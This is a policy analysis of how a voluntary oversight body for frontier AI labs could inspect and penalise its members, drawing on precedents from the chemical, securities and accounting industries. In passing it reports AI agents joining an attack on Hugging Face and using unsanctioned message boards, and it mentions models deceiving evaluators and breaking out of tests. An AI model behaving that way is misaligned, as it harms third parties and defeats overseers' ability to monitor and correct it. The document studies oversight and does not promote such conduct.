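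The firms that joined Responsible Care may have been the ones that found pollution hardest to cut and wanted help. If so, they would have improved slowly anyway, and the programme would look worse than it was. To get a better comparison, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger used reasons for joining that were unrelated to the plant they were studying. For example, local pressure on a Dow plant in New Jersey might lead Dow to join. Dow's plant in Louisiana would then be in the programme too, although nobody in Louisiana had put pressure on it. If membership reduced pollution, it should do so at the Louisiana plant.

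They found no such effect among 2,735 plants between 1988 and 2001. Members' plants did not reduce pollution per employee any more than comparable non-members' plants did. By some of their estimates, joining raised a plant's toxicity-weighted air pollution by 7 to 9 percent, enough to cancel about a year of the average plant's progress. Their method would be unreliable if cleaner techniques spread easily between a firm's plants, but they found no evidence of this in their statistical checks.

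### What the chemical companies gained

Responsible Care was much better at protecting the industry's reputation. Barnett and King's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* studied 92 accidents between 1980 and 2000, each of which injured or killed someone. For each accident, it measured how the share prices of other firms with chemical operations changed over the next five days, covering 735 firms in all.

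Before the Bhopal disaster, an average accident reduced the share price of other firms in the same line of business by about 0.3 percent. Between Bhopal and the start of Responsible Care, the loss was about 1.1 percent, so a company worth $10 billion could expect to lose about $110 million in market value after an accident at another company's plant. After Responsible Care began, the loss was negligible. Barnett and King tested whether this was because people had stopped thinking about Bhopal, but the time since the disaster did not explain the change.

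The improvement came when the accident was at a member's plant. Barnett and King think this was because members gave the public more information, through plant tours and meetings with local officials before an accident and a quick, coordinated response after one. But firms outside the programme benefited as much as members did, which is the free-rider problem from the four-lab example. The larger firms, which had the most to lose from a bad reputation, paid for the programme anyway.

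Investors may have been partly right to worry less. Other research has found that membership made accidents less likely, even though it did not reduce routine pollution. Members had more reason to prevent accidents, because an explosion makes the news and hurts the whole industry, while few people notice a factory that emits slightly more than it should. SAFA's members could behave similarly. They would have good reason to stop their agents from breaking into other companies, because the victims would complain, but less reason to be careful about how they used an untested model inside their own research departments, where nobody else would see it.

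A better reputation can also weaken the pressure that led an industry to found its overseer. King and Lenox make a related point by comparing chemical companies with fishermen. A fishing community that manages its fish badly has fewer fish to catch. A chemical company suffers from its own pollution mainly if other people object to it, so its trade association can help by changing public opinion instead of reducing emissions. Frontier labs are somewhere in between, because an AI catastrophe could kill the people who run them, but most smaller harms would fall on someone else.

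### Members who can be expelled

The chemical association gradually became stricter. In 1996 its board began giving the names of lagging companies to one of its committees, whose members urged those companies to do more. According to Nash's *Industry Codes of Practice*, some companies reportedly resigned under this pressure, although the association maintained that it had never expelled anyone. In 2000 the association decided to rank all 191 members on parts of their performance and show them the ranking.

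It had also offered members an outside review since 1994, but only about half had taken it up by July 2000. The reviewers checked whether a company had a plan for, say, a chemical spill on the road, but not whether the plan worked, and the company owned the report. AI labs have safety frameworks too, and an auditor who only confirmed that the documents existed would learn similarly little about whether they worked.

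Chemical distributors, who buy from manufacturers and sell to other businesses, went further. Their association suspended several firms in 1992 for failing to submit a self-assessment. It later expelled three firms for refusing to submit their environmental policies for review and nine for refusing an on-site inspection. By April 2000, inspectors had visited more than 120 companies and told three to fix their systems and be inspected again.

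The distributors were probably no more virtuous than the manufacturers, but Responsible Care required manufacturers to check on them, and each manufacturer did so in its own way. Many distributors were tired of repeated inspections and preferred a single one that all their suppliers would accept. A distributor that lost its membership could lose business. Some manufacturers later wanted more than proof that procedures existed, so they paid for inspectors to watch distributors unload hazardous chemicals from trucks.

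Nash concludes that large companies may enforce a code on their trading partners more effectively than on one another. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would probably also find it easier to police the companies that build products on their models than to police each other. Policing those companies could be useful, but it would leave the most dangerous decisions with the three labs.

The threat of expulsion can also affect who joins. In 2003 Michael Lenox and Jennifer Nash compared the programmes of chemical manufacturers, chemical distributors, textile makers and forestry companies, and found that those without explicit penalties tended to attract the more polluting firms, which could use membership to look better than they were. A body that never expels anyone may therefore attract worse members as well as allow worse behaviour. SAFA should still admit careless labs, but it should not let them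 advertise their membership as proof of safety.

Responsible Care has since fixed some of its weaknesses. King reports in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that the industry changed the programme's leadership, introduced outside verification and designed a way to discipline members that broke the rules. In later work with Lenox and another colleague, he found that members had become more likely to have management systems that reduced the toxic chemicals they generated. This is fair evidence that founders can strengthen a weak body later, although these founders took more than ten years and acted after outsiders had published embarrassing results.

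### Securities

Securities dealers needed a different remedy, because their voluntary body offered nothing that a dishonest dealer would miss. In 1933 Congress let industries write codes of fair competition with the force of law, and investment bankers wrote one. The Supreme Court struck down the provision for these codes in May 1935, and the bankers' code lapsed. Firms that wanted to keep something like the code formed the Investment Bankers Conference, which could not make dealers join and could do little to those that stayed out.

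The Conference's leaders worked with the SEC on the Maloney Act of 1938, which let dealers who traded outside the stock exchanges form associations under the SEC's supervision. The Conference turned itself into the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), which registered with the SEC in 1939 and much later became part of FINRA.

The Maloney Act allowed the association to forbid its members to give outside dealers better terms than they gave the general public. Suppose a bank was selling a new bond to the public for $100. It might sell the bond to a dealer in the association for $98, and the dealer would make $2 by reselling it. A dealer outside the association would pay $100 and make nothing. Many dealers depended on these discounts, so they joined, and the association could threaten to put them out of business by expelling them. Membership was voluntary until Congress made it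 compulsory in 1983.

The association did not need every dealer to join before it had any authority, because each new member left outsiders with fewer firms that would give them discounts. But this relied on a statute, without which an agreement among competitors to deny discounts to everyone else would have been legally risky.

The history only partly supports Hassabis's plan to start with a voluntary body and add legal force later. Congress acted quickly, three years after the code lapsed, and gave power to a body that the industry had already organised. But the Conference had not shown that voluntary oversight worked, and its weakness was one of the best arguments for the law. The dealers also faced an SEC that could otherwise regulate them itself. William O. Douglas, its chair at the time, liked to say that the government should keep a loaded shotgun behind the door. And the dealers had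 already seen a legally binding code in operation for more than a year.

Even with the SEC behind it, NASD failed to stop its most powerful members from overcharging investors. Dealers on Nasdaq, the market NASD ran, quoted prices in eighths of a dollar. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz found that dealers almost never quoted an odd number of eighths for 70 of the 100 heavily traded stocks they studied. The gap between the dealers' buying and selling prices was therefore at least a quarter of a dollar. If competition would have narrowed it to an eighth, an investor who bought and later sold 1,000 shares paid about $125 too much.

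In 1996 the SEC concluded that these dealers had too much influence over NASD, which had not policed them properly. Thomas writes that the scandal led the SEC to require more varied boards, with seats for the public. NASD also separated its regulatory work from running the market. Defenders of self-regulation usually say that an industry knows its own business better than a government agency does, an argument the Cato Institute does not find very persuasive. Here, the dealers who understood the pricing best were profiting from it, so their knowledge did investors little good.

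Two academics, not NASD or the SEC, exposed the problem, using price data that anybody could obtain. Researchers also discovered Responsible Care's failure from public records, but King and Lenox warn that such a study would be almost impossible in many other industries. Frontier AI is currently one of them, because outsiders can test released models but have no regular record of what labs do with their models internally. If SAFA published comparable figures for every member, outsiders could catch failures that its staff had missed or preferred to overlook.

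### Accounting

Accountants founded their overseer to avoid a law. After corporate scandals in the 1970s, committees in both houses of Congress accused the large accounting firms of being too close to the companies they audited, and some members wanted the government to take over. In 1977 the profession's main association responded with a system of peer review, in which one accounting firm checked another's work every three years. It also created a Public Oversight Board to oversee the reviews.

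The board's members were eminent people from outside the profession, and its first chair was John McCloy, a former president of the World Bank. But the board could not punish a firm, and the firms paid for it through their association. SAFA's founders have considered similarly distinguished people for its senior posts. A former secretary of state might be able to reach a chief executive by phone, but would have no more authority over a lab than McCloy had over an accounting firm unless the charter granted more.

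Peer review was lenient. There were only a few very large firms, and each knew that one of the others would soon review its work. In more than twenty years, none of the largest firms failed a review. Arthur Andersen audited the energy company Enron, which collapsed in December 2001 after hiding enormous debts. A few weeks later, Deloitte reviewed Andersen and gave it a clean report.

In May 2000 the accountants' association told the Public Oversight Board that it would not pay for an inquiry the SEC had requested. Auditors are not supposed to own shares in the companies they audit, but an investigation at PricewaterhouseCoopers had found more than 8,000 violations of independence rules. The SEC had asked the board to find out whether the other large firms had the same problem.

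The firms constrained the board without abolishing it or taking it over. They refused to pay for the investigation most likely to embarrass them. The board obtained a new charter with more secure funding in 2001, but after Enron's collapse the SEC's chairman announced plans for a replacement without consulting the board, and in January 2002 its members voted to dissolve it.

That July, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The SEC appoints its members, and most of them can't be accountants. An accounting firm must register with the board to audit companies whose shares trade in the United States, and the board can fine the firm or bar it. Most of the board's money comes from a compulsory fee on audited companies, so an accounting firm can't stop an inquiry by withholding payment.

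There is good evidence that the new inspections improved audits. Some foreign governments barred the PCAOB from inspecting local accounting firms that audited companies listed in the United States. In 2016 the accounting researcher Phillip Lamoreaux compared these firms with foreign firms that the board could inspect. The firms open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might go out of business and to report serious weaknesses in a client's financial controls. The two groups of countries differed in other ways, but the comparison is more informative than any evidence available for INPO.

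The statute that created the PCAOB did not remove every danger of capture. Between 2015 and 2017, PCAOB employees and former employees who had moved to KPMG gave the firm confidential lists of the audits inspectors planned to examine. KPMG staff went back over some of those audits before the inspectors arrived, and the firm paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. An AI lab that hired a tester from SAFA could learn the questions on a secret test in the same way, so waiting periods for departing staff would be worthwhile there too.

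### Which conditions frontier AI meets

Five differences among the industries seem likely to explain much of what happened.

| | Nuclear power | Securities | Chemicals | Accounting | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared reputation | Very strong | Moderate | Strong | Weak until Enron | Moderate |
| Number of members | Several dozen | Thousands | 130 to 191 | Many, but a few dominated | About five leading labs |
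| Outside threat | A regulator that could close any plant | A supervisor that could overrule the body | Possible new laws | Strong in 1977, then faded | Real but unpredictable |
| Something members needed | Insurance | Dealers' discounts | Little | Little | Nothing yet |
| Rivalry | Low | High | High | High | Very high |

Frontier AI clearly has few enough members, and they share a reputation to some extent and face some outside threat. SAFA does not yet control anything labs need, and the rivalry among its founders is about as intense as in any industry.

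The small number of labs is less of an advantage than it looks. Five large firms dominated American accounting in 2000, and this seems to have made their reviews of one another more polite. A lab that helped judge a rival's model would know that the roles might be reversed next time. SAFA could avoid this problem fairly easily by employing its own reviewers.

An accident at one lab would probably hurt the others. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, expects an "AI Three Mile Island" to damage the whole industry's reputation. But customers of an AI lab can switch to a competitor within days, which Pennsylvania households could not do with their electricity company, so a careful lab might gain more business from a rival's accident than it lost. Barnett and King's method could help show which effect is larger as more labs sell shares to the public. If an accident at one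 lab regularly lowered its competitors' share prices, the labs would have good reason to police each other.

The threat from government is much vaguer for AI labs than it was for nuclear companies. The NRC licensed every reactor, sent inspectors to every plant and had rules that roughly defined what would get a plant into trouble. INPO could therefore warn a chief executive that a particular failing might bring the NRC in. SAFA's staff could not honestly warn a lab that a particular failing might bring another freeze like the one in June. One of the bills in Congress could change this by creating a permanent regulator, which might make an industry body more effective even if the bill did not mention one.

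SAFA also needs an incentive like the dealers' discount or the nuclear companies' insurance. Trout wants policymakers to push the leading labs towards a specialised insurer, ideally one they own together, much like the nuclear arrangement. Access to rented computing power might also work as an incentive, although smaller labs would be wary because Google, a competitor, is one of the suppliers. NASD's discounts raised similar worries about exclusion, and Congress dealt with those by having the SEC supervise the association and hear appeals.

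Rivalry is the hardest condition to change. In the 1980s most American electricity companies had a regional monopoly, and state regulators usually let them recover reasonable costs from customers. A company that shut down a reactor for repairs lost money, but it did not lose customers to a neighboring company. It could also lend its best operators to an INPO team without helping a competitor. A frontier lab that takes a model offline to fix it can lose customers to other labs, and lending its best staff to a review team can help those competitors.

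The labs do not compete on everything, however. They lose little by sharing lessons from incidents, so SAFA could reasonably copy INPO here, with visiting teams and frank reports to the other chief executives. For decisions about when to release a model, securities and accounting are closer precedents, since firms in both industries stood to make money by being lenient. The overseers in both industries were ineffective until a statute backed them, and sometimes remained ineffective afterwards.

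### How much four cases can prove

These four cases all come from the United States and are well known because something dramatic happened in each, so they are not a random sample. Industries that tried to found an overseer and gave up within a year have left less of a record, so the cases may make founding one look easier than it is. Other overseers may have succeeded but never been studied because there was no scandal.

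INPO's success is particularly hard to interpret. It had a strong shared reputation, a regulator behind it, a link to insurance and members that hardly competed. One case cannot show whether any one of these would have been enough, whether INPO needed all four, or whether reactors would have become safer without it.

The failures are more informative because a single counterexample can disprove a general claim. Chemical companies shared a badly damaged reputation and still did not cut pollution faster than outsiders, so a shared reputation is not always enough. The accounting industry shows that a small group of large firms will not necessarily police itself well. NASD's dealers overcharged investors even though NASD had both a statute and a supervisor. Anyone who defends SAFA on only one of these grounds should explain why AI labs would behave differently.

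The record is also a poor guide to rare catastrophes. Chemical plants had several accidents a year, and unplanned reactor shutdowns were frequent enough for INPO to see whether its members were improving. An AI overseer might go ten years without the disaster it was founded to prevent and still not know whether it had made any difference. It would have to judge its progress by smaller events, such as agents that break out of tests, safeguards that fail and models that deceive their evaluators. These are an imperfect measure, because a lab could become very good at preventing small failures and remain exposed to a large one.

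The labs should start counting incidents before SAFA opens. Barnett and King complain that scholars often guess what problem an institution must have solved without looking at conditions before it existed. They could measure the effect of Responsible Care on share prices only because they had nearly ten years of accident data from before it began. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could agree now on what counts as an incident and publish their totals for 2026. If they wait until SAFA is running, no one will be able to tell whether a fall in reported incidents is real or due to a change in how labs report them.

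## Inspecting and penalising members by consent

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could publish their incident totals before SAFA exists, but outsiders would have little reason to trust the figures unless someone had checked them. An oversight body without legal backing can inspect only what a lab agrees to show and impose only the penalties it agrees to accept. Labs have recently shown outsiders a good deal, but none has publicly agreed to be penalised for failing an inspection.

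### What an inspector has to see

An inspector who tests only a lab's public product can assess that product correctly and still misjudge the lab. *Frontier AI Auditing* gives several examples. A lab may guard its best-known model well while its own researchers use another with far broader permissions. It may connect an approved model to a new tool or relax a filter, so that the old test results no longer apply. It may also secure its public service against hackers but store the model's weights carelessly, so that a thief could run the model without any safeguards.

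Inspectors therefore need to test unreleased models, including versions without safeguards, and to find out what staff use them for. They also need training records, because records of how a lab used its computing power can reveal an undisclosed training run. Finally, they need to talk to staff, because an engineer who worked on the last launch can tell them whether the team skipped any steps on the release checklist.

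Labs have good reasons to be careful with this material, since competitors and spies would like to see it too. Companies face a similar problem when one considers buying another. They usually use a "clean team" that reads the seller's secrets and keeps them from colleagues who could exploit them. SAFA's permanent staff could serve as the clean team for labs.

### How labs grant access now

At the end of 2025, most outside evaluators had the same access as ordinary users, according to *Frontier AI Auditing*. A few had more, under individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely saw. The labs could influence when an assessment took place, what it covered and what the evaluators published.

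Developers often give evaluators access one release at a time. In June 2026, for instance, METR published a summary of the tests it ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before the model's release. An evaluator in this position has to wait for another invitation before it can test the next model.

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all let METR study their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Each company received a private report and then decided which non-public evidence METR could use, according to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. Meta took part, though Zuckerberg rejected industry-wide coordination later that year. A lab that refuses to join SAFA might still admit an inspector that its rivals do not control.

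### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit can justify.

| Level | Time and access | What it could establish | What it could miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months, mainly testing one system from outside | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, glaring gaps in safeguards | Abilities that take unusual skill to bring out, anything the lab hides | $300,000 to $600,000 |
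| AAL-2 | Months, with partial access to models' internals, samples of training records, and interviews | Careless practice, selective reporting of good results, whether the lab followed its own release procedure | Secret training runs, sophisticated fraud, problems outside the sample | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Several years, with full access to models and authority to examine any decision | Most concealment, including major secret training runs | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring equipment | Several million dollars a year |
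| AAL-4 | Continuous, with checks on the hardware and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small secret training runs | Entirely new ways of cheating | Several million dollars a year |

The paper recommends AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and, soon, AAL-2 for the most advanced companies. It projected that AAL-2 would become practical by mid-2026. With heavy investment, AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year.

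The level SAFA needs depends on what its members promise one another. AAL-1 or AAL-2 would probably be enough for a promise to test each model before release, because everyone can see when a lab releases something. A promise to slow down development is much harder to check. An AAL-2 auditor assumes the lab is not actively deceiving anyone, which a suspicious rival would doubt. Labs that agreed to a slowdown would need at least AAL-3, and very distrustful labs might insist on AAL-4.

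Even a perfect audit can only check a lab against a standard, and hardly any standards exist in the most worrying areas. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful system might try to escape human control, and companies do not make standardised safety claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. Cotra works at METR, so this criticism comes from inside the field. For now, auditors can say with more confidence whether a lab kept its promises than whether those promises were enough.

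### Six days at OpenAI

On 29 July 2026, OpenAI agreed to let outside researchers investigate how its agents had behaved during the attack on Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms in unusual detail. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI chose the period they could investigate, 26 June to 13 July. The two sides agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had added.

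The questions covered what the agents did and why, but not whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the break-in had gone, or whether the company's planned fixes would help. OpenAI had said publicly that agents were already using unsanctioned message boards during training in May, but the researchers could not look into that either.

OpenAI originally planned a two-day visit and supplied about 285 records of agents' actions and reasoning, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out the limits of this material, OpenAI invited the researchers back twice, and they eventually saw about 1,300 records. The extra material allowed METR to correct some mistakes. For example, it had thought the word "PHASEONE" in the agents' messages referred to a stage in a project, but it was part of an agent's name. OpenAI deserves credit for supplying more data, but METR had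 no right to demand it. If OpenAI had kept to two days, the public would have received a less accurate account.

METR took no payment but used about $400,000 in free computing credits. It could not run the main model involved, which OpenAI had also made inaccessible to its own researchers, and it could not search OpenAI's systems directly. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report except a general description of its scope and terms. METR said that, apart from removals noted in the report, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions.

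A footnote shows how consent can affect an inspector's work. The researchers knew their report might discourage labs from inviting outsiders in after a future incident. They write that this "impacted judgment calls" while they were drafting the report and negotiating redactions, though they stand by their conclusions. Inspectors with a contractual right to return would have less reason to worry about discouraging future invitations.

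The inquiry still gave the public an independent account about six weeks after the attack ended, without a subpoena. A full investigation would also trace the misbehaviour to the training that caused it and judge whether the company's remedies would work. METR acknowledges that this could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder. For that, OpenAI would have had to agree to a much longer and more uncomfortable visit.

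### Evaluators inside Anthropic

Anthropic has promised something closer to permanent inspection. On 12 September, Amodei committed the company to "embedded evaluators" who would check whether it kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess training as well as finished models. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* that they would have the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams and could publish without the company's editorial control.

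Anthropic published the detailed terms a month later in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It announced that a team from METR had started work and that it was also using SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic gave the six METR researchers company laptops, office space and internal tools, and encouraged its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can make METR remove information in a few categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legal advice and the design of its models. According to Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

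METR's first large report from inside Anthropic was less open than those terms suggest. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR's staff had been at the company since 12 August, studying how much AI was speeding up its research. The work ran until 29 October and took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people, with about fifteen interviews and no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

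For that report, Anthropic could remove anything that was not already public. The work began two months before the company announced its narrower categories, so an earlier agreement may have governed it. Anthropic said it aimed to withhold information that "could accelerate other AI developers". That is a fair reason, since helping every lab go faster is unlikely to make anyone safer, but withholding the information also protects Anthropic's lead. Readers can't tell which reason mattered more for a given removal.

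SAFA's permanent staff could help with this problem by reading the complete version and saying publicly whether the hidden evidence supported the conclusion. They would have to keep that version from every employee of a rival lab, including any on SAFA's board.

METR has been willing to criticise Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) concluded that a company report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its own conclusion. Anthropic still gave METR access that August. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but said they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. These criticisms are better evidence of independence than a promise in a contract. However, neither review is known to have delayed a profitable model, so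 nobody knows how Anthropic would treat an evaluator whose findings did.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) answers with a flat no. Gyges argues that METR has too few staff and too many social ties to AI companies, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR acknowledges the ties, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some lab employees. Gyges is right about authority. Amodei compares the evaluators to bank supervisors, but a bank cannot revoke its supervisors' authority. Still, the public knows how much evidence Anthropic withheld only because METR reported it.

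More people and better methods would both help. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic could also sign a multi-year agreement of the kind Nguyen and colleagues propose, and promise to explain publicly any decision to end it early. Under the law that Amodei has since called for, the decision would no longer be the company's.

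### Publishing what inspectors find

Publication is the easiest penalty to impose, because the body can do it alone if the contract allows it. It can also be quick, as METR showed when it published its assessment a week after finishing work at Anthropic.

Whether publication hurts a leading lab depends on what the inspectors found. METR's criticisms in May concerned matters such as the sample size and wording of a staff survey, which few customers would follow. They would understand much more easily that a lab had released a model before the review was finished. Publication can also create legal trouble for a lab, especially if it has made specific promises rather than vague ones. Investors can sue a company that misled them, and the Federal Trade Commission can act against one that deceives consumers by claiming to follow a code it ignores.

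A lab might respond by hiding the evidence. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors draw an unfavourable conclusion when a company refuses access without good reason. SAFA could also publish a list of the requests each member had refused, leaving out any secret details. Google would then find it awkward to refuse something that OpenAI and Anthropic had allowed.

### Expulsion and contract damages

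SAFA's board could expel a member within days or weeks, depending on the procedure in its charter. At present an expelled lab would lose little except the right to call itself a member. Expulsion would also end inspections of the lab that most needed them. The board would do better to suspend the lab's votes and any members-only benefits while still requiring it to admit inspectors through the notice period.

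SAFA could instead sue for breach of contract. American courts usually award compensation for the loss a breach caused, and SAFA itself would lose very little if Google skipped a test. The people at greatest risk would not be parties to the contract. The members could agree in advance on fixed damages for a breach, but a court may refuse to enforce them if they are far out of proportion to the expected or actual loss. A lawsuit could also take years, by which time the model would be obsolete.

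An order to stop would be more useful than a financial penalty. The contract could let an emergency arbitrator tell a lab to hold a model back for a few weeks while the review continued, and SAFA could ask a court to enforce the order. This would hurt a leading lab, because it would lose the early sales that made cheating attractive. But the order would work only if SAFA heard about the release in time, especially if the model has open weights.

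### How large a bond would have to be

A bond is money that a lab deposits with a neutral party and forfeits if it breaks the rules. An independent panel could order the forfeiture within weeks. Because the neutral party would already hold the money, the lab would have to go to court to get it back.

Let G be what a lab gains from a breach, p the probability that inspectors catch it, and B the bond. A lab that cheats gains G and loses B with probability p, so its expected profit is G − pB. Cheating stops being profitable when pB is at least as large as G, which means

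B ≥ G/p.

If a lab would gain $2 billion from a breach and inspectors have a 40 percent chance of catching it, the bond must be at least $5 billion (2/0.4) to deter the lab. A $2 billion bond would not be enough, because the lab would lose it only 40 percent of the time.

This assumes that the lab keeps its gain even when caught. If an arbitrator could take the model off the market quickly enough to wipe out the gain, the lab would profit only when it escaped detection. The condition becomes

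B ≥ (1 − p)G/p,

which gives $3 billion. If inspectors also became good enough to catch 80 percent of breaches, $500 million would do. Better inspection and a power to stop releases can therefore replace nine tenths of the original bond.

A lab with revenue of $65 billion a year takes in $5 billion in about four weeks, so it could afford to post a $5 billion bond but would still feel its loss. If the bond earned 4 percent interest and the lab could have earned 10 percent by investing the money in its business, posting it would cost the lab $300 million a year even if it never broke a rule. A lab with revenue of $500 million could not post a bond that large, so the amount should depend on what each lab could gain by cheating, which is usually less for a small lab.

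The size of the bond also depends on the kind of cheating. Nobody can release a model to the public in secret, so p is close to 1 and a bond slightly above $2 billion would deter a breach worth $2 billion. If inspectors had only a 5 percent chance of detecting secret use of an untested model inside the company, the bond would have to be $40 billion, and no founder would agree to that. Delay also raises the required bond. If the panel needed two years to reach a decision, the $5 billion bond would have to rise to about $12 billion for the lab that values next year's payoff at 64 percent of this year's because the race may soon be over.

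Honest labs could be penalised by mistake, and a 1 percent yearly chance of wrongly losing $5 billion costs a lab $50 million a year on average. The panel should therefore be able to take only part of a bond for a minor breach. The money should not go to SAFA or rival labs, which would then profit from a guilty verdict. A victims' fund would be better. Founders would need legal advice before setting the amount, because courts can object to disproportionate penalties in bonds as well as in ordinary contracts. None of the reported plans for SAFA includes a bond.

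### Insurance as a source of authority

An insurer can punish a careless lab by raising its premium or refusing to cover it, usually when the policy renews each year. This would have little effect on the largest labs, which can pay for small accidents themselves and expect a large one to bankrupt them anyway. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI risks, thinks a carefully designed law could change this.

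An insured company may take less care because somebody else will pay for its accidents, which economists call moral hazard. But insurance also gives the insurer a reason to inspect the company, set conditions and make it bear part of each loss. Trout argues that insurance can reduce harm overall when the insurer's efforts outweigh the moral hazard. This is most likely for catastrophes that hurt people other than the company's customers, because the market does little to prevent those.

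Trout would require the few leading developers to carry insurance against the catastrophic risks that ordinary policies exclude, and considers this better than a broad requirement with shallow cover. Insurers that compete for clients may underprice the risk. The labs would own a mutual together and pay for one another's accidents, so they would have a reason to want one another inspected. The law would not let a lab use an insurer that it alone owned, because the lab would then be supervising itself.

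Such a law could give SAFA considerable authority without naming it. The mutual could refuse to cover any lab that broke SAFA's rules, and a lab without cover could not legally operate. The founders could set up a mutual by contract before the law passed, as the nuclear companies did when they tied their insurance to INPO's grades. But a voluntary mutual would have no power over Meta or any other lab that stayed out.

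The usual objection is that no insurer could pay for a catastrophe. If an AI-driven attack caused $100 billion of damage, the $500 million that private nuclear insurers offer would cover half of one percent. A mutual could cover more by collecting money from its members after an accident, just as American reactor owners must contribute when the damage exceeds their private cover. Five labs that each promised up to $5 billion could provide up to $25 billion, although the same disaster might ruin their finances when they had to pay.

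An insurer that could pay for only part of a disaster would still want to prevent it. But the mutual would lose $25 billion whether an accident cost $25 billion or killed millions of people, so it would have no financial reason to take extra care over the worst cases. It would also have almost no past catastrophes to base its prices on, and a discount meant for careful labs might reward little more than good paperwork. Insurance could pay for inspectors and give labs a reason to admit them, but it would be unwise to let an insurer decide alone whether a model was too dangerous to release.

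### Customers and cloud providers

A large customer can refuse a new model immediately, though it may take longer to replace one already built into its software. Even a lab that sells mainly to banks and governments might be little affected unless several of these customers acted together. A single customer might not want to give up the best model while its competitors kept using it.

Companies that rent out computing power could act within minutes. Ansari examined twenty technical methods for monitoring, verifying or restricting AI models in use and found that the basic technology for fifteen of them was already in commercial operation. But the methods work much better when the company running the model cooperates. An uncooperative company could lie about which model it is running, and no method was adequate against a highly capable operator with a state's resources.

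A provider also seems unlikely to cut off a leading lab over a missed test, since it would lose a huge client and interrupt the work of thousands of innocent customers. Google runs its own data centres, so no outside provider could cut it off. Providers could more usefully confirm how much computing power a lab had used. Inspectors could then compare those figures with the lab's own records and ask about any gap. This would raise the chance of catching a secret training run, so the lab could post a smaller bond.

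### What could work in the first year

In its first year, SAFA should focus on duties that inspectors can check without settling what counts as a safe model. Each founder could promise to submit every covered model (including those it uses only internally) by a fixed date, to wait for the review before using or releasing one, and to report serious incidents within three days. Disagreements about whether a model is too dangerous will come soon, but a new body will find it easier to punish a member for missing a deadline than for a disputed scientific judgement.

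The founders can easily afford AAL-2 audits of all three companies and an AAL-1 review of every major release. If each lab released four models a year, these would cost roughly $7 million to $10 million in total, based on the estimates in *Frontier AI Auditing*. That may be too low, because METR used $400,000 in computing credits in six days, but even five times as much would be a tiny expense for these companies. Finding the people will be harder, since teams of six at each of the three labs would require eighteen experienced evaluators.

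Google and OpenAI could start by accepting the terms Anthropic announced in October, with two additions: access for at least three years, and a complete copy of each report for SAFA's permanent staff. All three companies would let SAFA publish any breach or refusal of access without a vote by the members. An emergency arbitrator could order a lab to hold back a model until its review was complete.

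A moderate bond could support the reporting rule. If hiding an incident saved a lab $200 million in lost business and embedded evaluators had an 80 percent chance of discovering it, a $250 million bond would be enough. The founders might accept that amount, particularly if they trusted the panel that decided when a lab forfeited its bond.

This combination would probably deter a lab from hiding an ordinary accident or launching a product a few weeks early. It would be much weaker against a lab that secretly used an untested model to speed up its own research and expected to gain a decisive lead. SAFA could make such secret use riskier by having evaluators check which internal models staff were using, but it would need AAL-3 access to be confident of detecting it. A contract is also unlikely to include a penalty large enough to deter a lab that expects to gain that lead before anyone can collect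 the penalty.

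## Competition law and the step to public authority

A contract that makes three competitors hold back their products could break the law. The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and it applies to both nonprofit standards bodies and the companies behind them. Injured customers and competitors can sue for three times their losses. On 21 September 2026, nine days after Amodei called on the industry to slow down, Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported a suit accusing the four companies of coordinating a slowdown that could harm paying subscribers.

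Plaintiffs in such a case have to prove an agreement. Competitors may copy one another's behaviour if each decides alone, so several chief executives endorsing the same essay is weak evidence of an agreement. A signed SAFA charter would prove one in the next case, and the court would then consider what the members had agreed to do.

Courts condemn a few kinds of agreement, such as price-fixing, without considering any justification. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits and asking whether a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same benefits.

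### Sharing test methods

Labs take little legal risk by agreeing on how to measure whether a model can help design a pathogen. A common test lets customers compare models, and each lab can still release what it likes. Most of the legal risk comes from how individuals use the body's name.

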